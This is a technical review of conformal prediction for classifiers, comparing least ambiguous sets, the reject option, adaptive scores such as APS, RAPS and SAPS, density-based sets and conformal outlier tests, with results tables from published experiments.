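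The objection is sound, and the examples of Sadinle and colleagues support it. They simulated three overlapping clusters of points in a plane. At 80% coverage per class, the label set was empty in a region that included points where two or three classes were about equally likely. At 90%, this region was smaller and some points had several labels. At 95%, the empty region was gone. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels, Sadinle et al. (2019)*, a worked example from the Python conformal prediction library MAPIE, shows the same pattern, with empty sets along the borders between classes.

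Lei notes that some points with empty sets look like outliers while others are highly ambiguous. A user who sees only the empty set can't tell which kind of point it is. Vovk and colleagues nevertheless prefer the classifier with more empty sets when two classifiers return multiple labels equally often, because they regard a warning about an unusual input as useful. That reasoning applies better to scores that measure how unfamiliar an input is than to p(y|x).

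### Two ways to remove empty sets

The simpler repair is to fill each empty set with the single label an ordinary classifier would choose. Sadinle and colleagues show that this adds little ambiguity. If 3% of inputs have empty sets, filling them raises the ambiguity by exactly 0.03. Before filling, the ambiguity is at most the lowest achievable without empty sets, because ruling out empty sets only narrows the choice of classifiers. The filled classifier's ambiguity is therefore within 0.03 of that minimum.

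With two labels, filling the empty sets is exactly optimal. An empty set requires p(1|x) < t₁ and p(2|x) < t₂, and since the two probabilities add up to 1, the cutoffs must add up to more than 1. A set with both labels requires the cutoffs to add up to 1 or less. A classifier that returns any empty sets therefore never returns both labels, and filling its empty sets leaves every input with exactly one label.

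But filling empty sets can hide ambiguity. In the toy case with a target of 0.5, input 3 would get a single label even though A and B are equally likely. The bound would still hold if the user filled every empty set with the same arbitrary label, so the fact that it holds is not evidence that the added labels are sensible.

Sadinle and colleagues therefore propose accretive completion, which lowers the class cutoffs step by step:

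1. Start with the cutoffs that give the required coverage in each class.
2. For each class, calculate how much the ambiguity would rise if its cutoff were slightly lower.
3. Lower the cutoff that raises the ambiguity least.
4. Repeat until the cutoffs add up to 1 or less.

At that point no set can be empty, because the probabilities of all labels add up to 1 and cannot all be below their cutoffs. Coverage never falls during the procedure, since lower cutoffs only add labels. Each step is chosen only for its immediate effect, so the procedure may not find the best combination of cutoffs.

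When all classes share one cutoff, completion lowers it to 1/K if it is higher. In the toy case, the cutoff falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and input 3 gets both labels. The ambiguity is 4/3, compared with 1 after filling, but coverage is 0.833 instead of 0.667. The sets also show which input is ambiguous.

The stopping condition is stricter than necessary, because the sets may all be non-empty before the cutoffs add up to 1. This matters most with many classes. On ImageNet, the 1,000 cutoffs would have to average 0.001 or less, which could make many sets very large.

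In the Iris dataset, the cutoffs for 98% coverage of each species were 0.999, 0.585 and 0.660. Completion lowered them to 0.376, 0.203 and 0.411. Of the 150 flowers, 149 received one label, and the other, which lay on the boundary between two species, received both labels. The dataset was too small to split, so the researchers computed these results on the same flowers they used to fit the model.

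A larger test used handwritten digits scanned from postal codes, with 7,291 training images and 2,007 test images. The model estimated each label's probability from the ten most similar training images. Sadinle and colleagues set a coverage target of 95% for each digit, and some test images received empty sets. After completion, coverage on the test images was 98% and the sets contained 1.27 labels on average. The labels "3" and "5" appeared together in 109 sets, "4" and "9" in 55, and "0" and "7" in none. Many of the images that gained several labels through completion also look ambiguous to people, which is evidence against filling their sets with a single label.

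### The reject option

The reject option assigns a loss of 0 to a correct answer, 1 to a wrong answer and ρ to declining to answer. Naming the most likely label has an expected loss of 1 minus its probability, so the best rule is to name it if

max p(y|x) ≥ 1 − ρ

and to decline otherwise. With ρ = 0.2, the classifier answers only when its top label has a probability of at least 0.8. If ρ is above 1 − 1/K it never declines, because the top label always has a probability of at least 1/K.

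Sadinle and colleagues compared the two methods by choosing ρ to give both the same overall coverage. They counted declining to classify as returning all K labels. Besides the digits, they used measurements of 4,177 abalones, a kind of sea snail, to predict whether each animal was young, middle-aged or old. They also simulated a version of the abalone data with five age groups.

| Data | Number of labels | Coverage | Ambiguity, LABEL | Ambiguity, reject option |
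|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 98% | 1.27 | 2.09 |
| Abalone | 3 | 90% | 1.78 | 2.02 |
| Simulated abalone | 5 | 95% | 1.87 | 3.64 |

LABEL had lower ambiguity than the reject option in all 1,000 simulated datasets, although its coverage of one small class averaged only 53%. On the real abalone data, the reject option's coverage was less even than LABEL's, at 78% for middle-aged animals and about 95% for the other groups.

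Counting a refusal as all K labels makes sense for coverage, because a classifier that declines has not ruled out any label, and only the full set is certain to contain the true one. Counting it as an empty set would make every refusal a miss. Chzhen and colleagues point out that a refusal can correspond to either an empty set or a set of several labels, so the reject option gives less information than a set-valued classifier.

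However, the convention favours LABEL if it is meant to measure the burden on the user. By the Neyman–Pearson argument, no classifier with the same coverage can have lower ambiguity than LABEL when the probabilities are correct. The experiments can only show how large the difference is, and that depends heavily on K because a refusal counts as K labels. It counts as ten labels for digits and three for abalones, even though the user may pass the case to an expert either way.

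For the digits, the published figures imply that the reject option gave a single label more often than the LABEL sets did. Its ambiguity of 2.09 means that it rejected about 12% of images, since each rejection adds nine labels. The LABEL sets contained 2,553 labels and 703 pairs of labels in total, which is possible only if at least 389 of the 2,007 images, or 19%, had more than one label. The reject option would also have had the lower average ambiguity if a rejection counted as three labels instead of ten.

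The abalone results are similar. With the reject option, about 51% of the animals received no label. The LABEL classifier with 90% coverage per class had an ambiguity of 1.77 and never put "young" and "old" in the same set, so about 77% of its sets must have contained two labels.

Wang and colleagues explain this pattern by changing the objective. If the aim is to minimise the probability of returning more than one label, the best rule returns either the top label or all the labels (the reject option). They calibrated both rules to 95% coverage and added a compromise that penalises both the average set size and the share of sets with several labels. They ran one test on ImageNet with the image network ResNet-152, and another on four-option exam questions from the MMLU benchmark with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B.

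| Rule | ImageNet: average size | ImageNet: more than one label | MMLU: average size | MMLU: more than one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least ambiguous | 2.27 | 47% | 2.43 | 67.5% |
| Top label or all labels | 249 | 25% | 2.63 | 54.4% |
| Compromise | 2.48 | 37% | 2.48 | 58.7% |

The better rule depends on what happens after an uncertain prediction. The reject option creates less work if an expert starts from scratch whenever there is no single answer. But if a short list saves the expert time, a set of two or three labels is far more useful than a refusal. The compromise may suit many users, since on ImageNet it cut the share of sets with several labels by ten percentage points while adding only 0.2 labels on average.

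With only two labels, this choice disappears. A set with both labels is the same as a refusal, and both methods refuse when the top probability is too low, so at equal coverage they give the same results unless LABEL returns empty sets. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) studies a practical example, software that checks face photographs against the requirements of the International Civil Aviation Organization and can ask for a retake. In its tests, ordinary abstention rules tuned on the calibration data had false positive rates no higher than those of conformal methods at similar retake rates, but only the class-specific conformal method kept coverage of non-compliant photographs close to the chosen target.

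Hechtlinger and colleagues criticise the reject option for offering no confidence guarantee. Their criticism holds when the user picks ρ directly, but experiments by Wang and colleagues show that conformal calibration can provide the guarantee by choosing the cutoff for the top probability.

Even then, the guarantee covers refusals as well as answers. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, derive the error rate among single-label sets for problems with two labels. When total error is exactly α, it is

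(α − P(empty set)) / P(one label).

The formula holds because an empty set is always wrong and a set with both labels is always right. The formula also applies to the reject option with more than two labels, since returning all of them is never a miss. For the digits, 2% of all images were misses and about 88% received an answer, so about 2.3% of the answers were wrong. If a classifier with 95% coverage answered only a tenth of the time and had no empty sets, half of its answers would be wrong.

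## Making set size follow the difficulty of the input

The least ambiguous classifier keeps its average set size small by missing the true label more often on some inputs than on others. In the toy case, its set for input 2 contains the true label only 60% of the time. Requiring at least 80% coverage at every input raises the average set size from 4/3 to 5/3.

Most of that increase comes from exceeding the 80% target, because the larger sets cover the three inputs 90%, 100% and 100% of the time. A rule that sometimes omits a label at random can reach exactly 80% at each input, with an average of 0.89, 1.5 and 1.6 labels. Its ambiguity is 1.33, compared with 1.27 for the randomised least ambiguous rule. Equal coverage therefore requires only 5% more labels in this example, provided the probabilities are correct.

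### Adaptive prediction sets

Romano and colleagues turned this idea into a conformal score in 2020. Their method is known as adaptive prediction sets, or APS. It starts from the rule of adding labels from the most probable down until they reach the target. With the true probabilities, this gives the smallest fixed set with the required coverage at each input. If the total overshoots, the ideal rule omits the last label with probability

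(total − target) / (probability of the last label).

Suppose labels A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For a target coverage of 0.9, the set is A and B, whose probabilities sum to exactly 0.9. For a target of 0.5, A alone exceeds the target, so the rule omits it with probability (0.6 − 0.5)/0.6 = 1/6. It returns A five times out of six and an empty set otherwise, so the coverage is 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5.

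The matching nonconformity score for label y is

s(x, y) = (total probability of the labels ranked above y) + u × p(y|x),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn once for each input. In the example, the score of A falls between 0 and 0.6, that of B between 0.6 and 0.9, and that of C between 0.9 and 1. The true label is A 60% of the time, and its score is then spread evenly over an interval of length 0.6. The same holds for B and C, so the score of the true label is uniform between 0 and 1. With correct probabilities this is true of every input, easy or hard, and one cutoff of 0.9 gives 90% coverage at each of them. The score 1 − p lacks this property. True labels tend to have higher scores on hard inputs, so a single cutoff misses more of them.

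A real model's probabilities are estimates, so APS calibrates the cutoff in the usual way, with a separate random number for each calibration example. The rank argument then guarantees average coverage for any model. Coverage is only approximately equal across inputs, because no method can guarantee useful sets with exact coverage at every input. How much it varies depends on the model.

In *Knowing what you know*, Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi (2020) pursue the same goal in a different way, by predicting a separate cutoff for each input. They train a classifier on one part of the data and use a second part to predict how low the true label's score is likely to fall for each input. This prediction is the input's cutoff. They then use a third part to shift all the cutoffs by the same amount, which guarantees average coverage. With enough data, the method approaches equal coverage if the predicted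 cutoffs are accurate, even if the classifier's probabilities are wrong.

### The random term and empty sets

Because of the random term, the same photograph can receive different sets on different occasions. Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, points out that average coverage doesn't require the random term, because calibration works for any fixed value of u. In Boman's tests, APS did consistently better with a small constant in place of the random number. But with a constant, the scores are no longer uniform at each input, so the argument for equal coverage no longer holds, a drawback that can't be seen by comparing average set sizes.

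Randomised APS also produces empty sets, mostly for inputs that are easy for the model. If the top label has a probability of 0.99 and the cutoff is 0.9, the set is empty about 9% of the time. The least ambiguous classifier instead gives empty sets to the most ambiguous inputs. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) says that APS avoids empty sets, which is true only of versions that always keep the top label.

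A perfect classifier could have exactly 90% coverage at every input only by leaving the correct label out of its set 10% of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore consider exact coverage at each input a poor goal for tasks where the best possible model would be highly accurate, such as recognising everyday objects.

### Long lists of labels and the RAPS penalty

APS works less well when there are many classes. Suppose a model with 1,000 classes gives its top five labels a total probability of 0.90 and spreads the other 0.10 evenly over a tail of 995 labels, at about 0.0001 each. If calibration sets the cutoff at 0.93 instead of 0.90, the set grows by about 300 labels. The order of labels in the tail is mostly chance, so a true label there can be hundreds of places down the list. A few percent of such cases in the calibration set are enough to push the cutoff into the tail.

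Regularized adaptive prediction sets, or RAPS, add a penalty to the APS score:

λ(rank − k)⁺.

The rank is the label's place in the sorted list, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The first k labels carry no penalty, and each further place adds λ. With λ = 0.01 in the example above, each extra label raises the score by about 0.0101 instead of 0.0001, so raising the cutoff by 0.03 admits about three more labels instead of 300. The coverage guarantee still holds if the user chooses λ and k on data outside the calibration set.

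Angelopoulos and colleagues tested RAPS in 2020 on nine ImageNet classifiers that were standard at the time. In each of 100 trials they drew 20,000 images for calibration and another 20,000 for evaluation, and they applied temperature scaling first. They also tried sets of nearly constant size, which hold the top k or k − 1 labels for every image. The target was 90%, and these are four of the nine classifiers:

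| Classifier | Accuracy | Coverage of the uncalibrated 90% rule | Size, APS | Size, constant | Size, RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 88.9% | 19.7 | 2.42 | 2.00 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 89.5% | 10.4 | 2.63 | 2.11 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 89.5% | 16.2 | 5.72 | 4.43 |
| Inception | 69.5% | 88.5% | 89.1 | 6.30 | 5.32 |

In the paper's text, the ResNeXt-101 comparison is 19 labels against 2. Adding labels until their stated probabilities reached 90%, without calibration, came within 1.5 points of the target coverage on all nine models, so set size was a much bigger problem than coverage. Sets of constant size were also far smaller than APS sets, which means most of the reduction came from ignoring the tail of unlikely labels and only a little from adapting to each image.

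However, a strong penalty defeats the purpose of APS. The next table shows coverage by set size for ResNet-152, with k = 5 and a 90% target.

| Labels in the set | λ = 0 (APS) | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 88% | 88% | 89% | 93% |
| 2 or 3 | 91% | 91% | 92% | 94% |
| 4 to 6 | 91% | 91% | 92% | 83% |
| 7 to 10 | 93% | 93% | 91% | no sets |
| 11 to 100 | 94% | 93% | 86% | no sets |
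| 101 to 1,000 | 97% | 90% | no sets | no sets |
| Average size | 11.2 | 7.2 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

With λ = 1, no set has more than five labels. Nearly a third of the images get sets of four or five labels, and their coverage is only 83%. A light penalty of 0.001 gives smaller sets and more even coverage than APS. Users must therefore decide what to tune λ for. When Angelopoulos and colleagues tuned it for even coverage on ResNeXt-101, the largest gap between any size group's coverage and the target fell from 8.8 points to 4.8.

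### Scores based on ranks and distances

If the small probabilities are noise, a score could ignore probabilities altogether. Huang, Xi and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking* by replacing every probability in APS with the same constant, which leaves only the rank. The average set for Inception shrank from 88.2 labels to 6.3. But every image then receives either k or k − 1 labels, with the number chosen at random, so set size no longer indicates whether the image is difficult.

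Sorted adaptive prediction sets (SAPS) discard every probability except the highest, p_max. The top label has a score of u × p_max, and the label in place r has a score of p_max + λ(r − 2 + u). With λ = 0.2 and a cutoff of 0.9, if the model is 95% confident, the second label's score is at least 0.95, so the set holds at most one label. If the model is 30% confident, the set holds four. At a 90% target, SAPS sets averaged 2.98 labels across the ImageNet classifiers tested, compared with 3.29 for RAPS and 20.95 for APS. At a 95% target, the averages were 7.55, 8.57 and 44.67.

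Boman's 2026 benchmark suggests that simpler scores can produce even smaller sets. It averages set size over many error levels, from 0.1% up to the model's own error rate. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, APS averaged 15.5 labels, RAPS 9.9 and SAPS 9.6. A score based on how closely the output points towards a given label averaged 8.5 labels, and one based on the distance to the boundary where the label would tie for first place averaged 8.1. Boman used one setting of RAPS and SAPS for every model and dataset, so tuning them might close the gap. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether hard images are covered as often as easy ones.

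### Neighbours and repeated scoring

Two methods from 2026 use information that a single list of probabilities lacks. *DANCE* (Feng, Reich and colleagues, 2026) adapts CLIP's internal features to the task, then uses them to compare a new image with similar labelled images. It makes two lists of labels. The first contains the labels of the nearest images, up to a calibrated number of neighbours. The second contains the labels whose examples are similar enough to the new image's neighbourhood. The prediction set contains only the labels that appear on both lists. *DANCE* divides the user's accepted error rate, α, between the lists so that the prediction set misses the true label no more often than α allows.

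The researchers ran DANCE on 11 image datasets with two versions of CLIP and applied APS and RAPS to the same adapted features. The table gives average set sizes, with coverage in brackets.

| CLIP version and target | DANCE | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, 90% | 2.49 (93.0%) | 2.23 (90.4%) | 2.21 (90.4%) |
| ViT-B/16, 95% | 4.96 (96.3%) | 5.28 (95.2%) | 5.29 (95.2%) |
| ResNet-101, 90% | 4.11 (92.6%) | 3.13 (90.4%) | 3.12 (90.3%) |
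| ResNet-101, 95% | 8.07 (96.2%) | 8.96 (95.4%) | 8.98 (95.4%) |

DANCE has an advantage only at the stricter target, where its sets are smaller despite higher coverage. At 90%, its coverage exceeds the target and it returns more labels than APS. The experiments reused the calibration images as neighbours, so the formal guarantee doesn't apply to them, although a version with separate images gave very similar results. APS sets were no larger here than RAPS sets with a light penalty, which suggests that the APS score need not produce the huge sets seen in 2020.

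In *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models*, Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) move labels with high but unstable scores down the ranking, because a label can score well by luck. With CLIP, the score depends on how the label's description is worded, so they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase each description, scored the image against every version, and estimated how consistently each label stayed near the top.

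On ImageNet at a 95% coverage target, with 1,500 calibration images, this reduced the average set from 10.1 labels to 5.7, with actual coverage of 95.1%. Averaging the scores over the paraphrases already gave 6.9, so repeated scoring accounts for most of the gain and the empirical Bayes step for the rest. The gain also depends on the model, and the extra computation has little benefit when the model is strong. The average set shrank by 33.5% for a version of SigLIP2 with 65.6% accuracy, but by only 4%, from 3.1 labels to 3.0, for a version of MobileCLIP2 with 79.5% accuracy.

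### Measuring adaptiveness

Measuring coverage separately for each set size, as in the λ table, is a common test of adaptiveness. If coverage were 90% at every input, it would also be 90% among inputs whose sets have one label, two labels, and so on. But 90% coverage at each set size does not imply 90% coverage at every input. A method that returned five labels for every image and had 90% coverage overall would pass the test, because all images would be in one group.

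Results also depend on how researchers draw the groups, so Huang and colleagues treated every set size as its own group. However, some of these groups can be very small. For CLIP with RAPS, they report a worst shortfall of 90 points against a 90% target, which means that every set of some particular size missed the true label. This can happen when only one image received a set of that size.

Small groups can still point to a real failure. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026), RAPS tuned for small sets had 93.2% coverage on 17,778 images from OrganAMNIST, a benchmark of organs in CT scans. Only ten images received more than one label, and six of those ten sets contained the true one. Ten images are too few to estimate coverage, since six hits are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Having so few sets with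 several labels is a more serious problem, because roughly 1,200 sets missed the true label and almost all of those held a single, apparently certain label. Tuning for even coverage instead produced 1,244 sets with several labels and raised the average size only to 1.09.

Other tests group images by difficulty, often using the true label's rank in the model's predictions. This grouping can make an ideal method look bad. If three labels have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the target is 90% coverage, the ideal set holds the first two labels. Its coverage at that input is 90%, but grouping by rank gives 100% when the true label ranks first or second and zero when it ranks third. The groups are also very uneven in size, since a model with 80% accuracy ranks the true label first for 80% of images.

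Cauchois and colleagues proposed a test that measures coverage in slices of the data between two parallel planes, in many directions, and reports the lowest coverage in any slice that holds at least a chosen share of the examples. Because the test selects the worst slice, it will find one with low coverage by chance even if true coverage is the same everywhere, and *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) warns that it overstates violations when test data are scarce. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) describes the correction, which is to choose the slice on one half of the test data and measure its coverage on the other.

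Jang and Lee (2025), in *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction through Input Transformations*, estimate difficulty without using the true label. They add a little random noise to an image and record how much the model's output changes. Sorting 20,000 test images by this number gives 50 groups of 400, and the measure is the largest gap between coverage and target in any group. These are the averages over nine ImageNet classifiers:

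| Score | Largest gap, 90% target | Largest gap, 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| Least ambiguous | 30.4 points | 11.9 points |
| APS | 6.5 points | 4.3 points |
| RAPS | 15.5 points | 9.3 points |
| SAPS | 14.8 points | 8.6 points |
| Least ambiguous, separate cutoffs by difficulty | 5.0 points | 3.1 points |

A gap of 30 points at a 90% target means coverage of about 60% in the worst group, because coverage cannot exceed 100%. With 400 images per group, chance alone would produce a largest gap of almost 4 points at that target, even if true coverage were the same in every group. APS therefore comes fairly close to even coverage, but it had the largest sets, and the least ambiguous score had the smallest.

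The last row comes from Jang and Lee's own method, which sorts the calibration images by the same noise test and computes a separate cutoff for each difficulty group. Its sets were about as large as those of RAPS and SAPS. Some of its success is expected because the method and the measure define difficulty in the same way, and a different definition might show larger gaps.

### When to minimise average size anyway

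The least ambiguous classifier remains the better choice when every miss is equally harmful and the work grows with the number of labels returned. For example, a clerk might check each suggested product code against an item and lose ten minutes whenever the right code is missing. Extra labels on hard items would then save less time than the same number of labels on items where they are more likely to be right. The calculation changes if the hard inputs are patients with unusual symptoms, for whom a miss may do more harm.

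Scoring labels by their probability also has practical advantages. It needs no random numbers or tuning, and the cutoff limits how many labels noise in the tail can add to a set. A cutoff of 0.02, for example, admits at most 50 labels. The unevenness shrinks at strict targets, from 30 points to 12 in Jang and Lee's tests. If a user can identify the hard inputs in advance, separate cutoffs can correct much of the remaining unevenness without changing the score.

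## Returning no label for unfamiliar inputs

Most of the scores described so far start from p(y|x), which doesn't show how rare an input is because Bayes' rule divides by p(x). The model can even become more certain as inputs get stranger. Suppose each input is a single number. Values from class A follow a bell curve centred on 0, values from class B follow one centred on 3, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the classes are equally common. The odds of B against A are then exp(3x − 4.5), which is even at x = 1.5 but about 120 billion to one at x = 10, even though that input is seven standard deviations from the centre of B.

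Conformal calibration doesn't fix this. With 95% coverage per class, the least ambiguous classifier keeps A for values up to 1.645 and B for values from 1.355 upwards, so every number gets a label, however extreme.

### A density cutoff for each class

Hechtlinger and colleagues use p(x|y) instead, the density of inputs like x within class y. Their classifier handles each class separately:

1. Divide the class's examples into two parts.
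2. Estimate the density p(x|y) from the first part.
3. Compute the density at each example in the second part, and set the cutoff t_y so that a share 1 − α of them reach it.
4. For a new input, return every class whose estimated density is at least t_y.

In the example, a 95% target keeps A within 1.96 of 0 and B within 1.96 of 3.

| Input | p(B given x) | Least ambiguous set | Density-based set |
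|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 0.000006 | A | empty |
| 0 | 0.01 | A | A |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | A, B | A, B |
| 1.8 | 0.71 | B | A, B |
| 10 | almost 1 | B | empty |

A density-based set contains several labels when the input fits several classes, and it is empty when the input fits none. An empty set can also be a false alarm, as it would be for a member of A at −2.5. An empty set always misses the true label, so at most a fraction α of ordinary inputs can receive one.

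For a required coverage in each class, the least ambiguous classifier minimises the average set size over the inputs that occur. Labelling a region where no inputs fall does not increase that average. Guan and Tibshirani (2019) explain in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* that the density rule instead minimises the total volume of the labelled regions. It therefore avoids labelling empty space.

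The published formula for t_y leaves out the n + 1 correction, so coverage can fall slightly below the level the paper guarantees for every sample size. The usual conformal cutoff avoids this shortfall.

Each density and cutoff depends on only one class, so a user can add a class by estimating one more density, or remove a class by deleting its density. A softmax classifier would need retraining because its probabilities must add up to 1 over the new list of classes. If a neural network supplies the features, however, it learned them from the old classes, so they may not capture what distinguishes the new class.

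### Why the order of the densities is enough

The prediction sets don't require accurate density estimates, which are practically impossible to get in thousands of dimensions. If an estimator made every density in a class a million times too large, or squared them all, the cutoff would change in the same way and the sets would stay the same. The estimator only has to rank inputs roughly correctly from typical to untypical of the class. Hechtlinger and colleagues call this "ordering consistency". They offer it as an intuitive reason for their results and leave the theory to later work.

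A bad order doesn't reduce coverage, but it makes the method worse at excluding wrong classes and unfamiliar inputs.

### Results on ImageNet

To test the method on 1,000 classes, Hechtlinger and colleagues removed the last layer of Xception, a network trained on ImageNet, which left 2,048 features per image. They then fitted a kernel density estimator to each class. A kernel density estimator places a small bump at each training example and averages the bumps, so the density is high where the class has many examples.

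As a first check, they picked the class with the highest density for each image. This label was right for 72.1% of images, compared with 79% for Xception. The true label was among the top five for 86.3% of images, compared with 94.5% for Xception. These results are good given that the densities were estimated without comparing one class with another.

At 50% coverage, the prediction sets contained 2.7 labels on average, and 25.2% were empty. The remaining 24.8% of images therefore received only wrong labels. Xception's top label alone had much higher coverage, so the density method is a poor choice when every image is known to belong to one of the 1,000 classes.

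Individual images show both kinds of failure. With a coverage target of 30%, nine of the first 20 validation images received empty sets, including a bakery, a grey whale and a vulture. Two more received a single wrong label, "ski" for an alp and "sleeping bag" for a cradle. Separate cutoffs can also remove the right label before a wrong one. As the target fell, the set for a photograph of brain coral shrank from "brain coral" and "coral reef" to only "coral reef", and then to no label.

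### Noise, paintings and faces

The method did better on images from outside the 1,000 classes. Hechtlinger and colleagues tested it on 100 images of random noise, and it returned an empty set for every one, even with a 99% coverage target, which makes empty sets hard to obtain. The comparison network, Inception-v4, gave its top label, "kite", an average probability of only 8%, so a simple cutoff on confidence might also have rejected these images.

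Paintings by Jackson Pollock are a better test, because Inception-v4 assigned labels such as "ant", "poncho" and "spider web" to seven of the 11 paintings with a probability above 0.5. At a target of 50%, the density method returned an empty set for all 11. It also returns empty sets for about a quarter of ordinary photographs at that level, but 11 out of 11 could not plausibly occur by chance at that rate.

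An unfamiliar subject in an ordinary photograph was harder to detect. ImageNet has no boxing category, and Inception-v4 labelled a picture of Muhammad Ali standing over Sonny Liston "volleyball", with a probability of 0.38. The density method returned an empty set only once the coverage target fell to 45%. To reject this picture, a user would have to accept missing the true label on more than half of photographs of familiar subjects.

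The last of these tests used images from a different source than the training data. Hechtlinger and colleagues trained a network to classify gender on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with standardised poses. Its accuracy was 96.3% on other CelebA images but only 57.7% on IMDB-Wiki, where poses and framing vary more. They then applied the density method to the network's features. On CelebA, coverage was close to the target and nearly all misses were empty sets. On IMDB-Wiki, coverage was well above 57.7% when the target was high, but the method often returned both labels. When the target was low, it returned few wrong labels but many empty sets.

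Hechtlinger and colleagues regard this as a success where standard methods fail. The higher coverage is weak evidence for that, because always returning both labels would give 100% coverage. The useful result is that a user can get fewer wrong labels by accepting more empty sets. The user can't know the actual error rate on the new photographs without labelling some of them, because the two collections are not exchangeable.

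### Attacked images

An adversarial attack makes small changes to an image so that a classifier mislabels it. Hechtlinger and colleagues used four attacks on the first 200 images that the network ResNet50 classified correctly. DeepFool and FGSM were untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counted as a success. L-BFGS-B and PGD were targeted at a randomly chosen wrong label and changed the images more. The table shows how often the prediction set contained the true label and the attacker's label.

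| Attack | True label, 50% target | Attacker's label, 50% target | True label, 75% target | Attacker's label, 75% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 51.0% | 38.5% | 77.0% | 68.0% |
| FGSM | 49.5% | 37.5% | 75.0% | 72.0% |
| L-BFGS-B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 8.0% | 13.5% |
| PGD | 10.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% | 25.5% |

An attacked image can receive a set that contains the attacker's label but not the true one. In the L-BFGS-B results at the 75% target, 27 sets contained the attacker's label and 16 contained the true one, so this happened to at least 11 of the 200 images. At the 50% target it happened to three.

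For the untargeted attacks, coverage of the true label stayed near the target, but the sets often also contained the attacker's label. With DeepFool at the 75% coverage target, at least 45% of the sets must have contained both. The separate percentages for the two labels aren't enough to determine how many sets contained only the attacker's label.

The attacks also targeted ResNet50's own classification, not the density rule. An attacker who knew about the rule could search for changes that move an image into a dense region of the wrong class. The coverage guarantee does not apply to attacked images, because they are not exchangeable with the calibration images.

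### The cost of treating classes separately

A density method does not account for what distinguishes one class from another. In the example with two bell curves, the density rule gives both labels to 12.4% of A's members, while the least ambiguous classifier gives both to 3.8% at the same coverage. The difference can be much larger when most features are irrelevant to the classes.

Guan and Tibshirani simulated this with ten features, only one of which separated the two classes. A third of the test points were outliers, shifted along a different feature. They compared the density rule with a rule based on p(y|x) and with their own method, BCOPS, at a 95% target for each class.

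| Method | Ordinary points given only the correct label | Outliers given no label |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 57% | 46% |
| p(y given x) | 94% | 20% |
| BCOPS | 95% | 84% |

BCOPS uses a batch of unlabelled new inputs. For each class, it trains a classifier to separate that class's examples from the batch, and the classifier's output estimates how common an input is in the class relative to the batch. Outliers that form a cluster are common in the batch but rare in every class, so they get no label. BCOPS keeps the coverage guarantee for each class by training on one half of the data and calibrating on the other, then swapping the halves. But it needs many new inputs at once and can't learn much about an outlier that appears alone.

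In another test, Guan and Tibshirani trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 and added 6 to 9 at test time. The density rule performed worst on both the familiar and the unfamiliar digits. Even the rule based on p(y|x) labeled fewer of the unfamiliar digits at the same coverage. The features that separated the known digits also happened to distinguish the new ones, so the density rule can fail at detecting unfamiliar inputs, the task that motivates it. The ImageNet version has some protection against irrelevant features because Xception had already learned to distinguish the classes.

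The density method is also slow. A kernel density estimator compares each new image with every example it stores, and ImageNet has more than 1.2 million training images. Ye, Liu and Xing (2022), in *Robust Flow-based Conformal Inference (FCI) with Statistical Guarantee*, replace the kernel estimators with neural networks. For each class, they train a network to turn images of that class into random-looking numbers that follow a standard bell curve. An image from outside the class should produce numbers too far from zero, so they score each image by the sum of the squares of its numbers. They also fine-tune each network on images from the other classes, which restores some of the lost contrast.

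To test this, they left horses out of the training data for CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten kinds of object, and made horses 10% of the test images. An empty set counted as correct for a horse. With a 95% target, the new method's coverage was about 91% to 92%, and APS's was about 85%. The APS figure is close to what any method would score if it covered 95% of familiar images and never returned an empty set for a horse (0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%). The new method's guarantee holds only in the limit of perfectly trained networks, and even on CIFAR-10 without any horses, two of its three versions fell short of 95%, at 93.0% and 94.1%.

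### Outlier tests with a known false alarm rate

Detecting unusual inputs doesn't require class labels. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) start with any score that is higher for stranger inputs and compute it for ordinary calibration examples. They then give each new input a p-value, calculated as for a candidate label in full conformal prediction. Flagging inputs with p ≤ α raises a false alarm on at most a share α of ordinary inputs. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) applies such a test to language models specialised for one field. Its score measures how much dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) the model tolerates, on the hypothesis that it tolerates more on familiar inputs.

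Even a 1% false alarm rate can overwhelm a user. Among 10,000 bank transactions, ten of them fraudulent, it produces about 100 false alarms. Bates and colleagues therefore control the false discovery rate, the expected share of ordinary inputs among those flagged. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

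All the p-values are computed from the same calibration set, so they are not independent. If the calibration examples happen to have low scores, every new input looks strange. Bates and colleagues proved that Benjamini–Hochberg still works, but other standard tools fail. For example, Fisher's method, which combines many p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers, has a false alarm rate of about 20.5% instead of the intended 5% when there are three times as many test inputs as calibration examples.

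The guarantee again holds on average over calibration sets. Bates and colleagues also construct larger p-values that are valid for at least 90% of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration examples, this raises the smallest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046, which makes outliers harder to find.

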